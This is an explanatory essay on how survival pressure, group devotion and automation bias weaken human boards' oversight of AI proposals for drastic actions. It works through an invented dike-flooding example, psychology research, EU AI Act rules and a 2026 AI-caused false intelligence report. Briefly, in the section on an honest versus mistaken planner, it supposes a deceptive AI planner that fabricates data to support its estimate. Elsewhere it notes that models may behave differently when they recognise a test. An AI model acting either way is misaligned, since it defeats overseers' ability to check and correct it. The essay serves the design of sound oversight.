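# How survival pressure and mission commitment weaken human oversight of AI proposals

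## What overseers are asked to approve, and what evidence exists

Human oversight of an AI system means that people, called overseers, have the authority to approve, change or refuse what the system proposes. Operators who can only watch the system and report faults are not overseers. Most proposals that reach overseers are small, and if one turns out badly, someone corrects it the next day. A few are for drastic actions, meaning actions that do grave harm and are hard or impossible to undo, such as cutting off power to a hospital or flooding inhabited land.

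Such a request is hardest to judge when the system reports that the overseers' own city, company or country will not survive unless they act, and that nothing else will work. Survival framing means presenting a choice as one on which the existence of the overseers' own group depends. The claim may be true, so overseers who dismiss every claim of this kind will eventually dismiss a true one. They also can't accept every such claim without giving up oversight.

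### The flood example

This case and its numbers are invented. A seven-member water board is responsible for the dike that protects a city of 400,000 people, and all seven members live behind it. The river is rising. The board's AI planner estimates a 90% chance that the dike will fail and 2,000 deaths if it does. It proposes flooding a district of 12,000 people to relieve pressure on the dike. The planner estimates that this would kill 150 people and remove nine tenths of the risk to the city. It presents the flooding as the only measure that can work in time, and the board has six hours to decide.

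Expected deaths are an average: each possible death toll, weighted by its probability. On the planner's own figures the choice looks like this.

| | Refuse | Flood the district |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the dike fails | 90% | 9% |
| Expected deaths from dike failure | 1,800 | 180 |
| Expected deaths in the district | 0 | 150 |
| Total expected deaths | 1,800 | 330 |

At the planner's estimated 90% chance of failure, flooding leads to 1,470 fewer expected deaths than refusing. If *p* is the true chance of failure, refusing leads to 2,000*p* expected deaths and flooding leads to 150 + 200*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 8.3%. Even if the planner had overstated the danger tenfold and the true chance was 9%, flooding would still be very slightly better.

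That result is less robust than it seems, because the other figures come from the same planner. If the district would suffer 1,500 deaths instead of 150, the total for flooding rises to 1,680 and the advantage almost disappears, even if the dike is as weak as the planner believes. The table also counts only deaths, and it gives deaths caused by the board the same weight as deaths caused by the river. Many people would reject that equal weighting, and a board member who does could refuse the proposal without disputing any of the numbers.

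### Two ways to be wrong

An approval is wrongful if the evidence available at the time did not justify the action, and a refusal is wrongful if it did. The outcome does not affect either judgment. If the board floods the district on good evidence and engineers later find that the dike would have held, the approval was still right. Available evidence must include what the board could have found out within its six hours, because otherwise a board could excuse any decision by not asking questions.

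Suppose that an inspection within those six hours would have shown the true chance of failure to be 2%. Refusing would then lead to 40 expected deaths and flooding to 154, so a wrongful approval would cause 114 extra deaths on average. A wrongful refusal in the original case causes 1,470, about as many as thirteen wrongful approvals. This difference largely explains why survival framing is persuasive. A board that takes the planner's figures as given will see caution as the dangerous choice, even though it needs to check those figures.

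Making approval harder reduces wrongful approvals but can increase wrongful refusals. Suppose a hundred proposals like this one are made to many cities, and the evidence supports the planner's 90% in 90 of them but only 2% in the other 10. Suppose a review step stops eight in ten of the unjustified proposals and mistakenly stops one in ten of the justified ones. Boards that approve everything make 10 wrongful approvals, resulting in 1,140 expected deaths that better choices would have avoided. With the review step, they make only 2 wrongful approvals but also 9 wrongful refusals, and avoidable expected deaths rise to about 13,500. If 90 of the hundred proposals are unjustified instead, the same step reduces avoidable expected deaths from about 10,300 to about 3,500.

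The value of a safeguard depends on how often the planner is wrong in this kind of situation, and a board facing its first such request has no record to consult. If the board demands more certainty from the same information, it only exchanges one error for the other. New information can reduce both errors, but it takes time to gather, and near the deadline a delay can amount to a refusal. A holding action is a limited, reversible step that allows time for review. In the flood example, the board might start moving residents out of the district while an engineer inspects the dike.

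### Pressure, commitment and earlier choices

Several forces with different origins can push a board towards approval. Survival pressure comes from the situation. It affects anyone who lives behind the dike, including a member who joined the board last week and does not much like the city, and it goes away when the river falls. It differs from survival framing, which is how someone presents a threat. A planner can describe a real threat in flat language, or describe a minor one as a matter of survival.

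Mission commitment is a personal trait, a strong attachment to a group or its goal. A water board member who has spent twenty years protecting the city has it even when no flood threatens. Cities have good reason to want such members, who may know every weak point in the dike and may work through the night. The worry is that their commitment also makes "whatever saves the city" feel like a sufficient argument.

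Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it, so it requires an earlier decision. If the board flooded one district yesterday, the dike is still weakening and the planner now asks to flood a second, the board may continue because stopping would mean that yesterday's deaths achieved nothing. A board with no earlier decision to defend can be under intense survival pressure and strongly committed to its mission without any escalation. A remedy for one of these forces may therefore leave the others in place. For example, bringing in people who had no part in yesterday's decision weakens escalation, but if they also live behind the dike, they are under the same survival pressure as everyone else.

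All of this can happen with an honest AI. The planner may report its best estimate and be wrong, perhaps because a river gauge has slipped and reads half a metre too high, or because its designers fitted the failure model to dikes of a different construction. The board sees the same 90% and feels the same pressure whether the planner is mistaken or deceptive. Deception would be harder to detect, because an honest planner will usually produce whatever data the board requests, which may reveal the error, while a deceptive one might fabricate data to support its estimate. In both cases the board needs some evidence that does not come through the planner.

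### Three bodies of evidence

No known experiment combines devoted overseers, a threat to their group's survival and a proposal from an AI system. Such an experiment would be hard to run, since researchers cannot ethically endanger a real community to see what its leaders approve. Existing research covers related questions, and each kind lacks some element of the flood example.

Research on human crisis decisions covers governments, military staffs and emergency managers, along with laboratory groups that work under threat or time pressure. The historical cases involve real stakes and loyalty, which a laboratory cannot reproduce. But historians cannot rerun a crisis with different decision-makers, and they often study crises that ended badly, so decisions that went well under the same pressure are easy to miss. Laboratory studies allow proper comparisons, but the threats in them are much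 milder. In most of this work the advice comes from people, so it cannot show what changes when a machine gives the advice.

Research on people using AI advice can measure that change directly. An experimenter who knows the right answer can deliberately give wrong advice and count how many people follow it. Counting how many people reject good advice as well gives a rate for each kind of error. Much of this work concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Spatola (2026) summarises his own social psychology experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Systems that gave direct answers, instead of supporting deliberation, were associated with greater reliance over time, and that reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. He also found that human expertise still sways people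 more than algorithmic expertise does, which is a reason not to assume that a board will simply obey its planner. These studies are a limited guide here because participants rarely lose anything that matters when they make a mistake, while a board could lose its home city.

Some experiments place AI models in simulated crises. Researchers give a model a role, such as adviser to a government, and record what it recommends as the situation worsens. These experiments can indicate what drastic actions a model might propose and how much its proposals change with the wording of the task. They do not test whether a human board would agree. Models also change quickly, and one that recognises a scenario as a test may not behave as it would in a real crisis.

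Even if loyal groups under threat consider too few options, and people in calm conditions rely too much on AI advice, the two effects do not necessarily add up when a loyal group under threat receives AI advice. They might, because a frightened board wants an answer and the planner has one ready. But members whose own neighbours will drown if the planner is wrong also have a stronger motive to check it than any paid study participant. Findings from either literature give a reason to expect some effect in the flood example, but its size is unknown.

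### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop or sell high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both, in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

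Article 14 also names automation bias. Providers must supply the system in a way that lets overseers stay aware that they may come to trust its output automatically or too much, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. This is a modest requirement, because a board member can know that people defer to machines and still defer. Spatola makes a related criticism of public-sector rules in the United States, where he thinks policymakers may mistake the presence of a human for human judgment. Article 14 also does not address overseers who have a stake in the outcome or only a few hours to decide.

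Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance, by comparing a face or another bodily feature with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The recital behind the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies it by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The recital also allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. Two colleagues on the same water board would meet that standard, although they share a city and a mission. The rule does not cover the flood planner, however, and Article 14 sets no minimum number of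 reviewers for a proposal to flood a district.

The planner may not even count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. A river dike does not clearly fit any of these. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would also exclude systems that are only supportive or informational, and would limit this category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes an example of a high-risk system that links water levels to the management of locks during floods, but the reason given is that it protects road infrastructure.

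Annex III separately covers the dispatch of emergency services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classes a system that recommends where to send crews against a wildfire as high-risk, but not one that identifies flood-prone regions and suggests mitigation strategies. The planner falls between these examples, because it dispatches nobody but its recommendation is far more serious than a general forecast. An amending law of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), slightly strengthens the case for coverage. One of its recitals ties a safety function to the purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to people or property, which describes the planner well, but the law does not add dikes to the list. The planner could well fall outside Article 14, and a board would be unwise to assume that the law has required its supplier to provide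 for oversight.

In any case, the duties do not apply yet, because the same amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the planner counts as high-risk, a city that installed it in 2026 and did not significantly change its design could run it until that date without any of the measures in Article 14.

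## Choosing who reviews

European law leaves the city largely free to decide who reviews the planner's proposals. Most cities would choose people who know the dike and care about what it protects, like the seven members of the water board. Psychologists have studied how such devotion changes what people will approve, but none of their studies involved AI. Most participants answered questionnaires in calm conditions, and no group's survival depended on their answers.

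### What people will do for a group

Identity fusion is a feeling of complete oneness with a group. Fused people keep a strong sense of being individuals, but they treat the group's goals as their own. Researchers can measure fusion by showing people five drawings of two circles, one for the self and one for the group. The drawings range from no overlap to the self lying entirely inside the group, and people who choose the last one count as fused. Group identification, an older concept, means having strong ties to a group while keeping a personal identity separate from it.

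*Dying and Killing for One's Group* (Swann et al., 2010) compared fused and non-fused people using the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices another person. The paper reports four online studies with a total of 506 Spanish participants. Each study changed who was in danger and let participants choose to jump to their deaths.

| Situation | Choice | Fused with Spain | Not fused |
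|---|---|---|---|
| Five Spaniards are about to die | Jump to save them | 75% | 24% |
| Five Europeans are about to die | Jump to save them | 63% | 24% |
| Five Europeans are about to die | Divert the trolley so that it kills one Spaniard | 5% | 14% |
| Five Europeans and five Americans are about to die | Jump to save the Europeans | 88% | 10% |
| Five Europeans and five Americans are about to die | Jump to save the Americans | 0% | 0% |
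| Another Spaniard is about to jump, which will kill five terrorists | Push him aside and jump instead | 63% | 4% |

Group identification did not predict the answers in any of the four studies. Fused and non-fused participants differed greatly, but mostly in their readiness to give up their own lives, whereas the water board must decide whether other people should die. Only one dilemma let participants kill a bystander to save more people, and fused participants were less likely to do so (about 4 of 84, compared with 17 of 123 non-fused participants). This is only weakly reassuring, because most fused participants chose to die themselves, an option the board does not have.

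In the dilemma with two groups in danger, fused Spaniards were willing to die for Europeans, a wider group to which they also belonged, but nobody chose to save the Americans. If board members think of the district as part of their city, their devotion may likewise extend to its residents. But *Fusing concept to theory* (2025), a review of what fusion could contribute to research on crime, argues that people who are willing to suffer for a group expect its other members to do the same. A board member who would give up her own house for the city may think that the district's residents should accept the loss of theirs.

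Swann and colleagues (2014) proposed that emotion explains the willingness to die for a group, and ran seven studies to test the idea. They argued that strongly fused people react emotionally when they learn that fellow members are in danger, which moves them towards self-sacrifice, while weakly fused people think first of their own safety. If so, a warning that the city is about to flood would have the strongest effect on the board's most devoted members.

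Later research supports a link between fusion and extreme intentions but does not establish that fusion causes them. *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The average correlation was 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.43 for hostility to outsiders, which is closer to the flood decision than self-sacrifice is, but only four studies measured that hostility. Results varied widely, and 64 of the 106 results came from Spain. Most studies asked people once what they would do, so an unmeasured factor could explain both the fusion and the extreme answers. Varmann and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the theory, think the average is probably inflated.

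Critics also doubt that fusion differs from strong identification. In studies that measured both, fusion predicted extreme intentions better. Across all studies, however, this advantage appeared only in published ones, and the most common identification questionnaire predicted these intentions about as well as the best fusion questionnaire. A city can choose reviewers without settling this dispute, because people with stronger attachment on either measure tend to report more extreme intentions.

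Mason, Winter and colleagues (2022), in *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists*, studied people already committed to a cause, questioning 65 Leave and Remain campaigners outside the British Parliament in 2019 and early 2020. Most were fused with their campaign, and in both camps the fused activists were more willing than the others to consider extreme acts on its behalf. The sample was small and the acts were hypothetical, but the result came from a different team in a different country.

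### Loyalty to an employer

Workplace research may be a better guide for a public board than dilemmas about jumping from bridges. Unethical pro-organisational behaviour is wrongdoing that employees commit to benefit their employer, such as lying to customers or shredding documents. *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two field studies that found more of this behaviour among employees who both identified strongly with their organisation and believed strongly in returning favours. According to Brigham Young University's account, *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, the researchers had expected strong identification alone to predict the behaviour and were surprised that it did not.

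Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, later combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants and found a correlation of only 0.19 between identification with an employer and unethical behaviour meant to help it. Identification therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in this behaviour between employees. Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, compared two possible motives. Characteristics related to helping the employer had an average correlation of 0.09 with the behaviour, while those related to self-interest averaged 0.33.

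A city should therefore consider what board members personally stand to lose as well as how much they love the city. In the flood example, both make members more likely to approve, because every member lives behind the dike. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule removes a member with an unusual personal stake, so it would not help when all seven have the same stake.

*Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a review of 67 samples, found less misconduct among people who saw being moral as an important part of their identity, and among those who took responsibility. This modestly supports having each overseer sign a personal decision, although a correlation cannot show that signing would change anyone's vote. Office misconduct is also an imperfect comparison, because employees who shred documents usually know that they are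 hiding something, while the board would approve the flood openly and might consider it a duty.

### Values that people refuse to trade

A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for money or other material benefits, and it need not be religious. In an experiment published in 2007 by the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues, Israeli settlers and Palestinians judged possible peace deals. Among those who considered the disputed issue sacred, adding material incentives to a deal increased support for violent opposition to it. A symbolic concession by the other side reduced that support.

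*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier research in which people who called a value non-negotiable were more inclined to endorse extreme acts in its defence, including killing civilians. The researchers also ran six studies about gun rights and abortion, asking participants whether they would fight or die for their position. Sacred values alone predicted the answers in five of the six studies, but fusion was the strongest predictor when the researchers considered sacred values, fusion and moral conviction together. They found no sign that the three strengthened one another. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) puts more weight on the combination, and describes people who defend sacred values on behalf of a group they are fused with as particularly prone to costly sacrifices.

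A board member who treats the city's survival as sacred may hardly consider how many people would die in the district, and so risks approving a drastic action wrongly. Another member may believe that a government must never drown its own citizens, and so risks refusing a justified action whatever the evidence shows. Better data would not change either vote. Before appointing anyone, the city can ask what evidence would lead the candidate to approve a drastic action and what evidence would lead them to refuse it. The question is easy to ask, but people may misjudge how they would act in a real flood. The experiment on peace deals also suggests that the board should not begin its talks with the district by offering compensation, because residents who regard their homes as more than property could take the offer as an insult.

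### When devotion leads to dissent

Devotion can also make people object. People who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms more closely than other members do, but Dominic Packer's 2008 normative conflict model predicts that they will challenge a norm when they believe it harms the group. They care enough about the group to accept the trouble that dissent brings.

Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, reported four studies in support of this model. Strongly identified members became willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. Later evidence is less consistent. Bükün (2021), in *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent*, surveyed 362 employees and 282 students of a Turkish university about norms that could damage its image. People who saw a greater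 threat to the university's image also felt more conflict about the norm. Bükün expected this effect to depend on how strongly people identified with the university, but it did not.

Dissenters also risk punishment by their own side. In experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis, *Social Identity and Dissent* found that people punished members of their own camp more for breaking its norms when the violation brought those members closer to the opposing camp. People who identified strongly with their camp were especially harsh. A board member who argues for the district might face the same reaction if colleagues see the residents as opponents of the city.

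A devoted board's response therefore depends largely on which choice its members think would harm the city. Survival framing answers that question in advance by presenting refusal as the end of the city. The chair can get members to reconsider it by asking each of them to write down, before any discussion, how flooding the district could harm the city and how refusing to flood it could. Members might write that the water could reach the city by another route, or that people in other low-lying districts would never again trust an evacuation order. This might take ten minutes of the six hours.

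But it would do little for the people in the district, because it relies on concern for the city. A member who thinks these people's deaths would do the city no lasting harm would have nothing to write on their behalf. Someone else needs to speak for them, preferably someone who was appointed to do so and whom nobody can accuse of changing sides.

### Why steadfast people gain authority

How a city chooses its officials may also favour people who are reluctant to change course. In the first of three experiments in *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), 429 people read about a chief executive who had completed 90% of a product's development when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive paid to finish the product, and others that the executive abandoned it. Participants rated the executive who carried on about 0.4 standard deviations higher for both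 integrity and benevolence. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and might have been due to chance.

The second experiment used a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the researchers triple it, and the recipient decides how much to return. The 602 participants sent an average of 60% of their money to people who had carried on with the failing product and 47% to people who had stopped. In the third experiment, 1,589 participants made the product decision themselves. Those who carried on then returned 35% of the money, against 31% for those who stopped, so the extra trust was partly justified. The sums were small, and no pair of players played together more than once.

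A city that appoints people for their reputation for integrity may therefore end up with a board that escalates its commitment to a failing plan. Honesty with money does not show that members can recognise when a plan has failed. Their reluctance to stop would matter most after a first flooding, which is one reason to have different people approve the earlier steps and review the later ones. Secret votes might not solve the problem, because participants in the third experiment were about as likely to carry on in private as in public.

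Dorison and colleagues recommend that organisations let people change course without losing reputation. When filling a seat, the city could ask candidates to describe a project they stopped and explain how they decided, and count a good answer in their favour. A drawback is that residents may be slower to cooperate with a board known for reversing its decisions, and an evacuation depends on their cooperation.

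### Four kinds of panel member

None of these experiments compared whole review panels, so any ranking of panels is an informed guess. A city can choose among four broad options or combine them.

| Option | Knowledge | Speed | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | Strong on the dike, weak on the district | Fastest | Accepted in the city, but doubtful in the district |
| Outsiders with a vote | Technical skill, but little local knowledge | Slower unless the city briefs them in advance | Less partial, but not answerable to the city's voters |
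| A representative of those who would bear the harm | Strong on the district, often weak on engineering | Little delay if already appointed | Gives the district a voice, but others may see the member as partial |
| Rotating members | Some experience lost at each change | Slower while new members learn | Spreads power, but can blur responsibility |

Insiders are hard to replace in an emergency. A member who remembers where the dike leaked ten years ago may save an hour of inspection. But adding more insiders does little to correct an error that comes from pressure or loyalty.

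The city also cannot easily keep the most devoted insiders off the board. About 38% of participants in the studies by Swann and colleagues were fused with Spain. If the same share of potential board members were fused with the city, a seven-member board appointed without regard to fusion would include at least one fused member about 97% of the time. Candidates could easily defeat screening by guessing which drawing to avoid. Screening might also exclude the people most likely to object when the board is about to harm the city.

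Engineers from another river basin would not be under survival pressure and would have no local record to defend. They would also have less at stake personally, so they might check the planner's figures less carefully. A vote gives them a reason to prepare, and the board cannot ignore it as it could ignore advice. But living elsewhere does not guarantee detachment. Varmann and colleagues describe earlier research on foreign fighters who were more fused with the Kurds than with their own ethnic groups. The city should therefore ask outside candidates about their ties to it, including friendships and past contracts.

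A representative of the district would face the opposite survival pressure and would probably favour refusal. If that member had a veto and always used it, every justified proposal would be wrongly refused. There is still a case for including a representative who is not impartial, because residents know things about the district that the planner and the board may not, and people whom the board may kill have a strong claim to be heard. Hearing a representative would not amount to obtaining the residents' consent, since no representative can consent on behalf of 12,000 people.

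Rotation brings in members who have no history with the board. This may matter more after a crisis, because shared hardship can increase devotion. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* reports that sharing painful experiences produces fusion, based on groups that included military veterans and football fans. A board that has fought several floods together may therefore have become more devoted. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (2025) suggests that time away might weaken the effect. However, Varmann and colleagues report that when events such as a royal scandal lowered Spaniards' average fusion with their country, the people who had been most fused tended to remain so. Rotation is therefore more dependable for bringing in new people than for weakening the devotion of existing members. The city should rotate members outside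 the flood season, so that nobody is learning the job during a flood.

### A panel for the flood board

None of the board's seven members lives in the district the board may flood. The city could keep the board for ordinary decisions and set up a separate seven-seat panel for drastic actions. Three seats would go to current board members, two to engineers from other river basins and two to residents of the district. Under a simple majority, the three board members would need at least one other vote to approve the flooding, and the two residents could not block it alone. The other four board members could still advise the panel.

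This arrangement works only if the city prepares it before the flood season. Six hours is too little time to find two independent engineers and explain the dike to them. The city would have to brief them every year, name substitutes and decide how long to wait for someone who does not answer. The planner might also propose flooding a different district, so every low-lying district needs to choose its representatives in advance. Residents would then learn that the city has considered flooding their homes, which could anger them and lower house prices.

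People in the city may object that the district would hold two of the seven seats with about 3% of the combined population. The district's claim to those seats is that the panel's decision would put district residents in danger. Not everyone in the city will accept this reasoning, and it is better to have the argument before a flood than during one.

The representatives may help most by improving the planner's estimate of 150 deaths in the district. They may know of a nursing home that the planner's data omits, or that the only road out floods first. If the true figure were ten times higher, flooding would lose almost all its advantage. A few phone calls in the first hour could show whether the estimate is plausible. The outside engineers should check the representatives' reports as carefully as the planner's figures, because people whose homes are about to be flooded have a reason to overstate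 the danger.

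## Checking whether the threat is real

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with a false warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An AI chatbot had helped to produce the claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

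An analyst at a special operations command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the military's standard report format. The result looked like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as one.

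CNN had four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two, including one of the first pair, said military planes were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces part of CNN's article, adds that officials looked into the report only just before the operation. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong, and they called the operation off. One source thought the report had "almost started a war", although that is one person's judgment.

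CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the public also does not know how officials discovered the error. If a compulsory check caught it, the military has a safeguard that worked, though very late, but it may only have been lucky that one officer was suspicious. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the services had no shared guidelines for catching them, which gives some reason to suspect luck.

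The commanders nearly took a drastic action because of a threat that nobody had checked, even though nobody had told them that their country's survival depended on boarding the ship and the chatbot had not proposed the boarding. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see the sources. The panel in the flood example should therefore first ask which gauges and records the planner's 90% comes from, and how old they are.

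### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The analyst in the ship case seems to have made an error of commission. The commanders may not have known that a machine was involved, so their mistake may have been ordinary trust in a colleague's work.

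Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is more reliable. In the flood example, automation bias could lead the panel to wrongly approve a proposal after a false alarm, while algorithm aversion could lead it to wrongly refuse one after a true alarm. The same panel could make both mistakes on different occasions, and correcting one bias does not correct the other.

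*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and in 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, the members of the public had all attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

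| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

In these rounds participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves. The percentages appear to be shares of all such rounds, including those where the advice could not have led to that error. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets' advantage is about the same on both measures.

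The figures for rejected advice are less reliable. The study counted anyone who did not switch to the right answer as having rejected the advice. According to the paper, the comparison covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' figure comes from 516 rounds, about as many as one would expect if the researchers had included every easier round with AI advice. Many of the cadets counted as rejecting right advice may therefore have had the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

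The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6% when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human made almost no difference to them. The young members of the public hardly responded to either fact. A city could therefore give the panel the planner's test results along with its estimate, although people without the cadets' training might ignore the results.

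Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets, but their study cannot show this because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people gained experience of AI in between. The cadets were also volunteers earning a small amount of course credit, and no one's survival depended on their answers, so their low error rate is weak evidence of how a flood panel would perform if its members feared for their lives.

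### Experts who miss visible errors

Experts do not always correct a machine's mistakes, even when the mistakes are in front of them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made 8 a fair mark, and others saw only one, which made it 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI had.

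When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark on average. Those who thought it came from an AI ended up 0.3 points further away, an increase of 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no measurable difference. Most of the error therefore occurred whichever label teachers saw.

Megalokonomou's explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* is that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers who rated the grader as more able did change its harsh marks less, but they gave these ratings only after marking. The teachers also rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations. If the explanation is right, a flood panel might trust a planner more when its forecast is alarming than when it is mild. Nobody has tested this, and the teachers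 had no deadline or stake in the mark.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they give the city no reason to assume its most technically confident panel member will catch the planner's mistakes.

Medical experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. A planner that has made good forecasts all season could build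 trust in the same way before making a serious mistake. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians also relied on an AI's wrong classifications of patients when they had the information to correct them. In one of the two experiments, the physicians did not notice that the treatment they were giving had no effect.

Other studies find that people trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, report that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found the same in an online fact-checking task, but their participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. This combination would be especially bad for the flood panel, whose members might doubt the planner's 90% figure and still not check it.

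Telling people that an AI can be wrong may not help much. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of cells. In the first phase, on images where a simulated AI gave wrong advice, the error rate was 4% among people working without the AI, 35% among those who had its advice, and 32% among those who had the advice and a warning. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when the rates were 24% without it and 15% with it. A reminder takes almost no effort, so the panel should have one anyway.

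### Petrov and the Vincennes

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not alert his superiors. He was right, and as Keating notes, some people credit him with saving the world. People often cite his decision as an example of a human keeping a machine from causing a catastrophe. But they celebrate Petrov because the alarm was false, and an officer who dismissed a real attack on the same grounds would have made a terrible mistake.

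Five years later, on 3 July 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from an airfield that military jets also used. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* gives the number of dead as 290.

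Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that result. The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contradicts this account. In it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, writes that Aegis collected accurate data but that its makers had never presented it as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew had to make that judgment.

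The crew made mistakes in reading and passing on the data. One operator picked up a signal that suggested an F-14, but it may have come from another aircraft near the airfield. The airliner was climbing, but 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member began reporting that it was descending. Three others agreed with him, though the inquiry could not tell whether they reached that conclusion independently. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* states that another American ship, the Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. According to the inquiry, the captain of the Vincennes had tactical command of the Sides.

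According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the admiral who led the inquiry concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". The chairman thought correct altitude reports would probably not have changed the captain's decision, because the captain had less than five minutes to decide and the aircraft was flying towards him without answering warnings. The chairman was defending his own service's officers, so his view deserves some caution.

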